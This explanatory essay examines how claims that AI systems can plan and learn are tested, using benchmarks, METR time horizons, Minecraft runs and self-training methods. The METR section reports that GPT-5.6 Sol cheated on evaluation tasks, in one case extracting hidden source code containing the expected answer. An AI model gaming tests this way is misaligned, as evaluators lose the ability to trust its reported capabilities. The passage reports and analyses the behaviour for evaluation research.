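# Claims that an AI system can plan and learn what it needs to learn, and how they are checked

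## What a capability claim says

A capability claim is a statement that a particular AI system can do a certain kind of task under certain conditions. Developers make such claims when they launch products, researchers make them in papers, and customers and governments act on them. In December 2025 Integral AI, a company founded in 2021 by two former Google AI researchers, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model", which it said learns new skills on its own. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term for broadly human-level AI that has no agreed definition. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a model and described it in the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, as the most intelligent in the world.

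### The parts of an AI system

Suppose an office switches to a new spreadsheet program called Tally. It came out last week, its commands are unlike those in older programs, and it updates totals only after the user "seals" a sheet. The manager wants an AI system to produce the monthly sales report in Tally.

The core of such a system is a model, a very large mathematical function that turns input such as text or a screenshot into output. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so a model whose training ended last year has nothing about Tally in its weights. It can get information about Tally only through its context, which is the text and other data available to it while it works, such as the manager's request, some pages of the manual, a picture of the screen and a record of the last few clicks. The software around the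 model, called the harness, controls what input the model receives, what information is kept for later and what actions the model can take. For instance, the harness can pass the model's clicks to Tally and save the model's notes to a file. The "system" is the model together with its harness, tools and stored notes.

The harness can matter as much as the model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. The model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a running summary, the same model scored 38.3%. In the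 office, the first harness would make the model work out again after each click why its totals aren't updating. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports a similar jump in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a change of harness.

A claim about "the model" is often a claim about a whole system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate its parts and a test of the bare model would not represent what people use. They concede that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

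### What a complete claim has to state

To check a claim, a reader needs to know which system and tasks it covers, what the conditions were, how well the system did, and whom it was compared with.

A product name may not identify exactly which system was tested. In the fine print under its Astra results, OpenAI says it ran its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the instructions and tools differ. The difference may well be harmless, but ChatGPT customers are not getting exactly the system OpenAI tested.

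Tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. A Tally benchmark might consist of 100 reports to build, with one point for each report whose figures are right. If a developer trains its model on those 100 reports, the score no longer shows whether the model can cope with an unfamiliar program. To prevent this, the benchmark's makers can keep a private test set, which is a set of tasks they withhold from developers.

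Keeping the test tasks secret does not completely solve the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 on one of the foundation's earlier tests, which uses grids of numbered colours. The prompt did not mention the test's name or its colour code, yet the model's reasoning used the right code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), which strongly suggests that its training included a good deal of similar material. Private tasks could also lose much of their value without being leaked, because a developer can have a model invent tasks like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, up to millions of tasks, until nothing in the private set is really new to it.

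The conditions of a test include the harness, the time and money allowed, access to the web, and any human help. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that leaves these out applies only to the configuration tested. They audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Many recent models can be set to reason at length before they answer, which can change results a great deal, but only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed whether this setting was on.

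A single success does not establish a high success rate. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the job of building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention by a human, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. This shows that the task is feasible but, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it is little evidence of how the next twenty attempts would go. Scores also vary from run to run, and evaluators often ignore this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

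The comparison group matters because "better than a human" could mean better than an accountant with ten years of spreadsheet experience or better than someone using Tally for the first time. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and who work with the same instructions and tools.

A complete claim about Tally would read something like this: "This model, in this harness, with the manual but no web access and two hours per report, built 83 of 100 unseen reports correctly at the first attempt; office workers new to Tally, with the same manual and the same time, built 71." Someone could check every part of that claim. Integral AI's announcement lists three criteria for AGI and reports that robots picked up skills without supervision, but it names no skill and gives no score or test conditions.

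### Four kinds of claim and what would refute them

The simplest capability claim reports a score on a test. Another evaluator can refute it by running the same system under the same conditions and getting a result too different for chance to explain. Errors tend to arise when people draw conclusions from the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that developers and researchers often present benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. A score can be accurate while the conclusion drawn from it is false. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds this somewhat ironic, because researchers originally adopted such benchmarks to move from broad claims about general intelligence to narrow, concrete problems, and they now use the scores to support broad claims again. The broader the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs, and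 evidence against any of them can undermine the conclusion.

A claim that an ability exists, such as "it can teach itself new skills", can be read in two ways. If it means "it has taught itself at least one new skill", a single genuine success proves it, and no number of failures elsewhere will refute it. A critic has to challenge the success itself, for example by showing that the skill was already in the training data or that a person quietly helped. If it means "it can teach itself any new skill", one clear failure refutes it. People who announce such abilities rarely say which they mean, and the weak claim is easy to prove but the strong one is more impressive. Naming a class of tasks and a success rate removes the ambiguity. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) does roughly this when it defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across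 groups of similar test items. Under that definition, a single failed item is only an observation, since the cause might be ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. A single success presumably deserves the same caution.

One kind of capability claim is that a system has crossed a threshold, which can be checked only if the threshold is written down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for grading dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical, and OpenAI states that Astra meets it in cybersecurity. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes the level as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that the evidence falls short of that threshold, perhaps because the target systems were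 poorly protected or because experts steered the model through the attack. Objecting to where OpenAI set the threshold would not refute the claim.

The last kind of claim is that an ability is absent, for example "no AI system can learn Tally". One success refutes such a claim, but failures support it only weakly because they may result from poor elicitation. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and harness. Kapoor and colleagues list incidental obstacles that can stop a capable agent, including a CAPTCHA, a request limit and a malfunctioning button. The harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's result of 13.3%, so that result did not show the most the model could do.

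Claims that AI lacks a capability are common in the research literature, and they often go further than the tests behind them support. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. The median paper used a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time. They note that using an older model does not make a paper's conclusion false. They did not rerun the studies, and a newer model might have failed too. A developer's assurance that a model stays below a danger threshold has the same weakness, since it also claims that a capability is absent.

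### Three abilities in one sentence

"It can plan and learn what it needs to learn" sounds like one ability and contains three.

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where they lead before taking them. Learning after training is lasting improvement from experience after the developer's training ends, whether the system stores it in notes or in changed weights. Identifying a learning need is recognising something that the system does not know or cannot do and must acquire to reach its goal. Burnell and colleagues also separate these abilities. They put planning among the "executive functions" that direct behaviour towards goals, and treat learning as a faculty of its own. They place knowledge of one's limits and the choice of what to study next under metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

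A system using Tally could plan well but lack the other two abilities. With the whole manual in its context, it sees that sealing a sheet too early will lock the discount column, so it enters the discounts first and builds a correct report. It loses that context when the session ends, so next month it needs the manual again and does no better than before. If the manual lacks the page on currencies, the system guesses without noticing that it is guessing.

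Another system might be able to learn but not plan. After a trainer drills it on individual commands for a week, it performs each one faster and more accurately, and it still does so a month later. It cannot combine the commands to produce a report, because it does not look ahead. It also never asks for a drill on currencies, so the trainer has to notice that it needs one.

A third system might be good only at identifying what it does not know. When asked for the report, it replies that it does not know how Tally converts currencies and cannot total the foreign sales until it does. This reply is correct and useful, but if someone explains the conversion, the system forgets it by the next session. It also cannot work out what order to do things in, even when it knows every command.

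Real systems show at least part of this separation. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) compares two well-known designs. In STaR, from 2022, a model attempts problems, and a fixed procedure trains it further on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Its weights change and it improves, but people supply the problems, the procedure manages their order, and the model never assesses what it lacks. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, tracks what it can already do, chooses its next task accordingly, and stores each new skill as a small program it can reuse. Its designers still fixed how it learns, so it controls only what it learns.

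The combined claim is false if any one of the three abilities is missing, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a polished demonstration of a finished report may be good evidence of planning without showing any lasting learning. The available tests are also uneven; Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that benchmarks had large gaps in several areas, including learning and metacognition.

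### Why the label AGI adds little

Calling a system AGI does not settle whether it can plan, learn and notice what it still needs to learn, because definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

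The charter's definition concerns how well a system performs, while ARC Prize's concerns how it acquires its skills. A developer could train a system thoroughly on every common office program and most other kinds of paid work. That system could outperform people at most jobs and satisfy the charter, yet make no progress with Tally until the developer trained it again. A system that learns any skill at a human pace, but has only just started learning, would satisfy ARC Prize's definition while doing no job better than the people who already hold it.

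Neither definition can be tested as written. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and these would give different answers. "Any skill" covers an unlimited range, so no finite set of tasks can establish it, although one clear failure could count against it. Integral AI's own definition requires a system to learn new skills without human help or ready-made data, to do so safely, and to use no more energy than a human would in learning the same skill. The energy condition is unusually concrete, but the announcement gives no energy figures. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News) reports limited agreement among researchers on what the term means and no clear way to measure it. OpenAI may be moving away from the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the principles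 the company published that year as less concerned with AGI than its charter was.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition, according to Axios. ARC Prize, whose benchmark Astra had just nearly completed, called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Brockman and ARC Prize could agree on all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

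## Planning and how it is tested

Of the three abilities, planning has the oldest theory and the clearest tests. A computer can check a proposed plan if someone has specified the problem precisely.

### What a planning problem is

A planning problem has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a transition function T(s, a), which gives the state that results from taking action a in state s. It also has a starting state, a cost for each action, and a goal, which is a condition that some states meet. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last one leads to a state that meets the goal. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

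In a small version of the Tally report, the user has to enter sales figures and discounts and seal the sheet. Sealing locks the discount column but leaves the sales column open. A state is defined by whether the sales are entered, whether the discounts are entered, and whether the sheet is sealed, which makes eight states. Entering the sales takes five minutes, entering the discounts three, and sealing one. A "clear" command takes one minute and makes the sheet blank and unsealed again.

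The plan "discounts, sales, seal" is valid and takes nine minutes. "Sales, seal, discounts" is invalid, because the discount column has locked by the third action. "Sales, seal, clear, sales, discounts, seal" is valid but takes sixteen minutes, so it is not optimal.

### Ways of finding a plan

A system that has the transition function can search for plans. It starts from the blank sheet and lists every state that one action can reach: only the sales entered, only the discounts entered, or only the seal on. A second action leads to three new states, each with two of the three things done. Sealing reaches the goal if the sales and discounts are in, and entering the sales reaches it if the discounts are in and the seal is on. If the sales are in and the seal is on, the only way to continue is to clear the sheet. The search has now found every three-step plan without using Tally.

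This works for eight states, but each further yes-or-no question doubles the number, and thirty questions give more than a billion. Planning programs therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first. One common estimate ignores anything an action would undo and adds up the actions needed for each unmet part of the goal. For the blank sheet, the estimate is three, which is correct. For the sheet with sales in and the seal on too early, it is two (clear, then discounts), but the correct number is four because clearing also removes the sales and the seal. The estimate is still useful. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared it with the length of the shortest plan in three kinds of puzzle and found an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

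If nobody supplies the transition function, a system can learn one from experience and search with that. It might seal a practice sheet, observe that the discount column has gone grey, and record the rule that sealing locks that column. The plan is only as reliable as the learned rules. A system that has only ever sealed finished sheets has no record of the lock, so it will accept the plan "sales, seal, discounts" and discover the error only when the third step fails. It then needs to correct its rules and plan again from its current state. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra builds compact sets of logical rules like this for unfamiliar games.

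A language model can also write a plan directly as text, look for mistakes in it and write a better one. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) studies a loop in which the same model writes and criticises the plan. A model that missed a mistake when it wrote the plan may miss it again when it criticises the plan. An outside program that runs each plan through the true transition function avoids this problem. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) cites earlier tests in which a model paired with such a checker solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of delivery problems. The pair can fail to find a plan, but any plan it returns is valid as long as the checker's description of the world is right.

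### Planning or recall

A language model that produces a correct plan may have worked out what each action would do, or it may have pieced the plan together from solutions to similar problems in its training data. An observer cannot tell which when the problem is a familiar one.

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a benchmark that researchers have used to distinguish planning from recall of remembered text. Its best-known puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A variant, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of actions, such as "stack", and relations with unrelated words, but keeps the states, actions and solutions the same. A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels and does equally well on both. A system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the variant.

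For years, language models did poorly on the original problems and much worse on the renamed ones. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that neither GPT-3 nor its successor InstructGPT solved any problem with five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues found that by September 2024 the best conventional language model solved 62.6% of 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks, but no such model reached 5% on the renamed versions. Even with a glossary that translated the strange words back, GPT-4 reached only 10%. A model that could plan in the original vocabulary should have regained most of its score with the glossary, so this was strong evidence that the models relied on recall.

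The same paper contains the first serious evidence on the other side. OpenAI's newly released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. To rule out the possibility that the renamed puzzle was in its training data, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, and the model still solved 37.3%. Names clearly mattered a great deal, but recall of familiar wording cannot easily explain how it solved over a third of the problems with random names. Its planning was also fragile. It solved 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it correctly labeled the problem unsolvable only 27% of the time and produced a full, useless plan 54% of the time. A conventional planner solved all 600 ordinary problems in about a quarter of a second each.

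Newer models have closed most of this gap. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The study has since been extended to later models. The table shows how many tasks each system solved, first with meaningful names and then with random strings in their place.

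| System | Meaningful names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Recall could also explain Gemini's result if the model recognised the puzzles despite their disguise. In its written reasoning, it often identified a puzzle from its structure, for example recognising a grid with pushable boxes as the game Sokoban. This happened regularly in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. If recognition explained most of the result, disguising the puzzles should have lowered the model's score much less in the domains it recognised. By Corrêa and colleagues' figures, its total fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. So I would not put much weight on recall as the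 explanation for this model's score.

Performance still depends partly on names, though. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues reported that one language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40% as they renamed Blocksworld's vocabulary step by step. The model never refused a problem. The extra failures came from badly formed actions and from actions that were impossible at that point, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of what the strange symbols meant. Another limitation is that Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Conventional planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, and even when any valid plan will do, they use a tiny fraction of the computing power that language models use.

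### Evidence from inside the model

These tests all look at behaviour, but researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has chosen an endpoint before writing the words that lead to it. The best-known case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit".

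A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, so it could in principle look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. To find out whether it does, Lindsey and colleagues used a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to something recognisable. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect. This is much better evidence of planning than just finding the word inside the model, because it shows that the early activity influenced the ending.

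The finding covers one model, one kind of verse and a distance of a few words, and the features only approximate what the model computes. *What's the plan?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, dividing this kind of planning into a forward part, in which the model forms a representation of the goal, and a backward part, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. Activity that affects only the last word would not meet the second requirement. The paper reports evidence for both parts across 23 openly available models.

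Other results give weaker evidence of planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal activity of models in three families, and more easily in larger models, but found that only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on this information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers artificially strengthened the features for a chosen rhyme. This changed the middle of the line by more than random variation would in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with fewer than 2 billion. The experiment shows only what models can do with this help. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* finds that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead without such help.

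There is good evidence that some models look a few words ahead internally, though researchers disagree about how common this is. Little can be inferred from it about tasks that take hours, where a model can write its plan in text and the hard part is carrying it out.

### Why long tasks are hard

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the whole task, then the chance of finishing is pⁿ. A system that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, while one that is 99.9% reliable has about a 90% chance. The first system has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of completing 693. A small improvement per step can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability on long tasks.

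A system that can correct its mistakes is more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a system that gets each step right 99% of the time notices nine in ten of its mistakes, and can undo them and try again. Only about one step in a thousand then goes wrong for good, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and corrected none. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, with roughly one extra attempt.

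Retrying only helps if the mistake can be undone without too much time or effort. In Tally, if the system seals too early, clearing the sheet takes a minute and re-entering the sales takes five, but a wrong report emailed to every customer can't be taken back. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, since a system that misunderstands the discount column will probably make the same mistake every time.

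### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their performance on long tasks by the time people need to complete them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. In a simple form the curve is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ), where t is the human time and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. The chance is one half when t = h, so h is called the 50% time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

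A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. The agent often finishes such a task several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail through independent errors at each step. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and the people used for comparison are new to the project.

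METR's tasks are becoming too short to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) gave three estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20.

The spread comes from cheating, which METR detected more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and widens the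 interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. Only the longest tasks can show where the success rate of a model this strong drops to one half, so the treatment of a few tasks can move the whole curve.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not cheated. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. The lowest figure can still be compared with METR's usual results, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says it would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

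The trend is clearer than the latest individual figures. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's horizon when it answers without any written reasoning, and the result is in line with the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes for mathematics. The forecasters behind this estimate had expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028.

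### GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft

Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building, is a longer test than any on METR's list. To reach the final opponent, the Ender Dragon, a player has to open a portal using up to twelve "eyes". Each eye is made from an ender pearl and some blaze powder, which both come from dangerous creatures. In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI let Astra play for 141 hours through an ordinary computer interface. According to Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026), Astra built a semi-automatic farm for blazes, collected six blaze rods and three pearls, and got further than any previous AI system. Six rods make enough powder for all twelve eyes, so it mainly still needed pearls.

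Astra then put its valuables in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed that set where Astra would return after dying. Astra did little except grow potatoes for the next several hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Vals AI said the model appeared "defeated", but Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026) points out that the behaviour does not demonstrate human emotions.

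The explosion set Astra back a long way, but not to the start, because its blaze farm was in another dimension of the game and survived. A sensible new plan would have been to secure food, make a bed and basic tools, and return to the farm. Astra's work on potatoes fit the first step, but it stayed on that step for hours. It wrote itself a note never to leave critical items in an unguarded chest again, which was a reasonable lesson about avoiding the loss, but it had no effective plan for recovering. One run is not enough to tell whether the cause was the model, the record of earlier play available to it, or errors in reading the screen, such as when it mistook sugarcane for a creeper.

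A month later a different system did recover, repeatedly. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four Google DeepMind agents that killed the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes despite dying 605 times. They ran 2,783 short programs, with about one death for every five. If a death had ended the game, and deaths had occurred independently at that rate, the team would have had roughly a 1% chance of getting through its first 20 programs. When one agent drowned carrying all twelve eyes, it and a teammate each told a third agent where the items were and when they would vanish, and the third agent collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

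This does not show that Gemini plans better than Astra, because the two played under different conditions. The Gemini agents played on Easy, received the state of the game as text and acted by writing code, while Astra had to work from the screen. The Gemini agents also had teammates and shared notes. ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐* (2026) describes a run in which the effect of conditions is even plainer. The engineer Ronak Malde paired Astra with a fast decision-making model and beat the dragon in under nine minutes, but Malde had set the game to Peaceful, chosen the world and route in advance, and supplied known coordinates.

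Even the Gemini team's recoveries were sometimes slow. The dragon killed its agents 69 times, and they fought it for hours before one of them pointed out, about 21 hours into the run, that crystals on the surrounding pillars kept restoring its health. The agents then worked out how to climb the pillars, destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

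## Learning after training and how it is measured

To get better at Tally from one month to the next, a system has to keep something from its experience. It can keep this in its context, in stored notes or in its weights.

### Learning in context

If a system seals a sheet too early, a record of the mistake stays in its context. The model uses its whole context each time it produces output, so that record can influence every later step without any change to the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It can take effect after a single example, and nobody has to decide beforehand what is worth remembering.

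The improvement lasts only as long as the context does. A harness can extend it by running many tasks as one long conversation, but the conversation eventually reaches the model's context limit. The harness then has to drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. The summary can omit what the model learned, for example by keeping "built the March report" but leaving out "seal last".

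Evidence on whether more context helps is mixed. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on long tasks with room for a million tokens (words or parts of words) than with room for 200,000, by 5.8 points out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's page on a benchmark built on a board game, reports results that vary by model. When compaction (summarizing earlier context to save space) came early, at 250,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points worse but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points better. The few useful lessons in a long record may be hard to find among thousands of routine moves, and some models seem to cope with this better than others.

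### Learning in notes

Notes are text that the system saves outside its context, such as "enter the discounts before sealing". Next month the harness puts them back into the context, and the model can act on them. In the simplest arrangement, the model keeps one notepad, and the context includes all of it at every step. Once the notes no longer fit in the context, the system has to select which ones to include. Mem0, a widely used memory program, extracts short memories as the system works and looks up the most relevant ones for each new step.

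A good note helps only if the system retrieves it and the model uses it. A note can also be wrong ("sealing breaks the discount column") or out of date, for instance after an update to Tally removes the lock.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did not use relevant notes it had taken. The agent worked through 20 clinical studies in order, estimating survival for the same 36 groups of patients each time. No study measured everything, so some groups could only be estimated from earlier studies. At the fifteenth study, this applied to 28 groups. The agent's notepad held relevant evidence, but the agent decided that those groups belonged to some other study and submitted identical estimates for all of them.

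Agents can also maintain their notes poorly. When the auditing organisation Generality Labs reviewed Epoch AI's board-game test in July 2026, it found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. But people can read a notepad and delete a bad line, which is much harder to do with a model's weights.

### Learning in weights, and catastrophic forgetting

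Further training can put a lesson into the weights. Usually, a training program runs the model on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough examples about Tally, the model's output could reflect the fact that sealing locks the discount column, without the lesson taking up space in the context or having to be retrieved.

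The same weights also hold everything else the model knows. Training on Tally examples measures errors on Tally only, so a change that damages the model's knowledge of an older spreadsheet program does not count as an error. When new training destroys earlier abilities, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training so that damage to old abilities counts as error too. Another is to limit how far important weights may move, but a model whose weights barely move also learns little. Researchers call this tension between keeping old knowledge (stability) and taking in new knowledge (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma.

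Weight updates can cause forgetting, but they are not always a worse choice than notes or context. On one task, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found in *CLaaS* that weight updates with replay transferred better to new work and caused less forgetting than learning in context. Notes and context also cause forgetting, because old and new experience compete for the same limited space.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

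Deployed models rarely update their own weights, but researchers have built systems in which the model does part of the updating. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called SEAL. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of implications, such as restatements and logical consequences. A standard training procedure then adjusts the model's weights using this list. Finally, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

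SEAL also trains the model to write better lists, so that it learns to prepare its own study material. For each practice passage, the model writes five lists. SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each list and tests every copy. It then trains the original model to produce more lists like the one that led to the best test result.

Before this training, the model, which has about 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it directly on the passage raised its score only to 33.5%. Training it on implications it had written itself gave 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing them, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model had to learn 200 passages at once, SEAL reached 43.8%.

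In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on grid puzzles and succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing. The result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers tested the model on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because it could solve them with the right training settings, and it solved all eight with settings designed by people.

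Zweiger and colleagues also tested repeated updates. They gave the model a series of passages, updated its weights after each, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on those earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL has no safeguard against forgetting, so there may be room for improvement, but the current method does not let a model keep learning indefinitely.

SEAL automates less of learning than its name suggests. *Self-Adapting Language Models* pairs every passage with questions and correct answers supplied by people, because the method cannot score a list without them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the model produces only training data and settings, while the procedure that changes the weights stays fixed. SEAL is also slow, since each candidate list takes 30 to 45 seconds to test.

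### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint, Fan, He and colleagues let a model change its weights directly. They gave an open Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights graded answers to maths problems and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its own weights. The session blocked ordinary training. The model could run itself only 20 times, either to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems or to inspect its internal activity.

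The model's main weakness was that it often failed to finish its answers. In one session, about 80% of its practice answers hit the length limit, but 96% of those it completed were correct. The model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, tried edits in several layers, discarded those that made things worse, and submitted a small change to one early layer. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

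Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it on reserved practice problems and showed the model the result. The model ended five of the next eight sessions without submitting anything. In three of these, every edit had failed the model's own tests, and in the other two, the model withdrew an edit after the check showed almost no benefit. The three submitted edits brought accuracy to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. Only the first gain was small enough to be chance. Two sessions under an earlier version of this set-up had also produced no edit.

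The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in 48 layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes those layers discard old information faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose (6.6 points). The edit seems to have helped the model finish more answers, which is useful, but there is little sign that the model learned any new mathematics.

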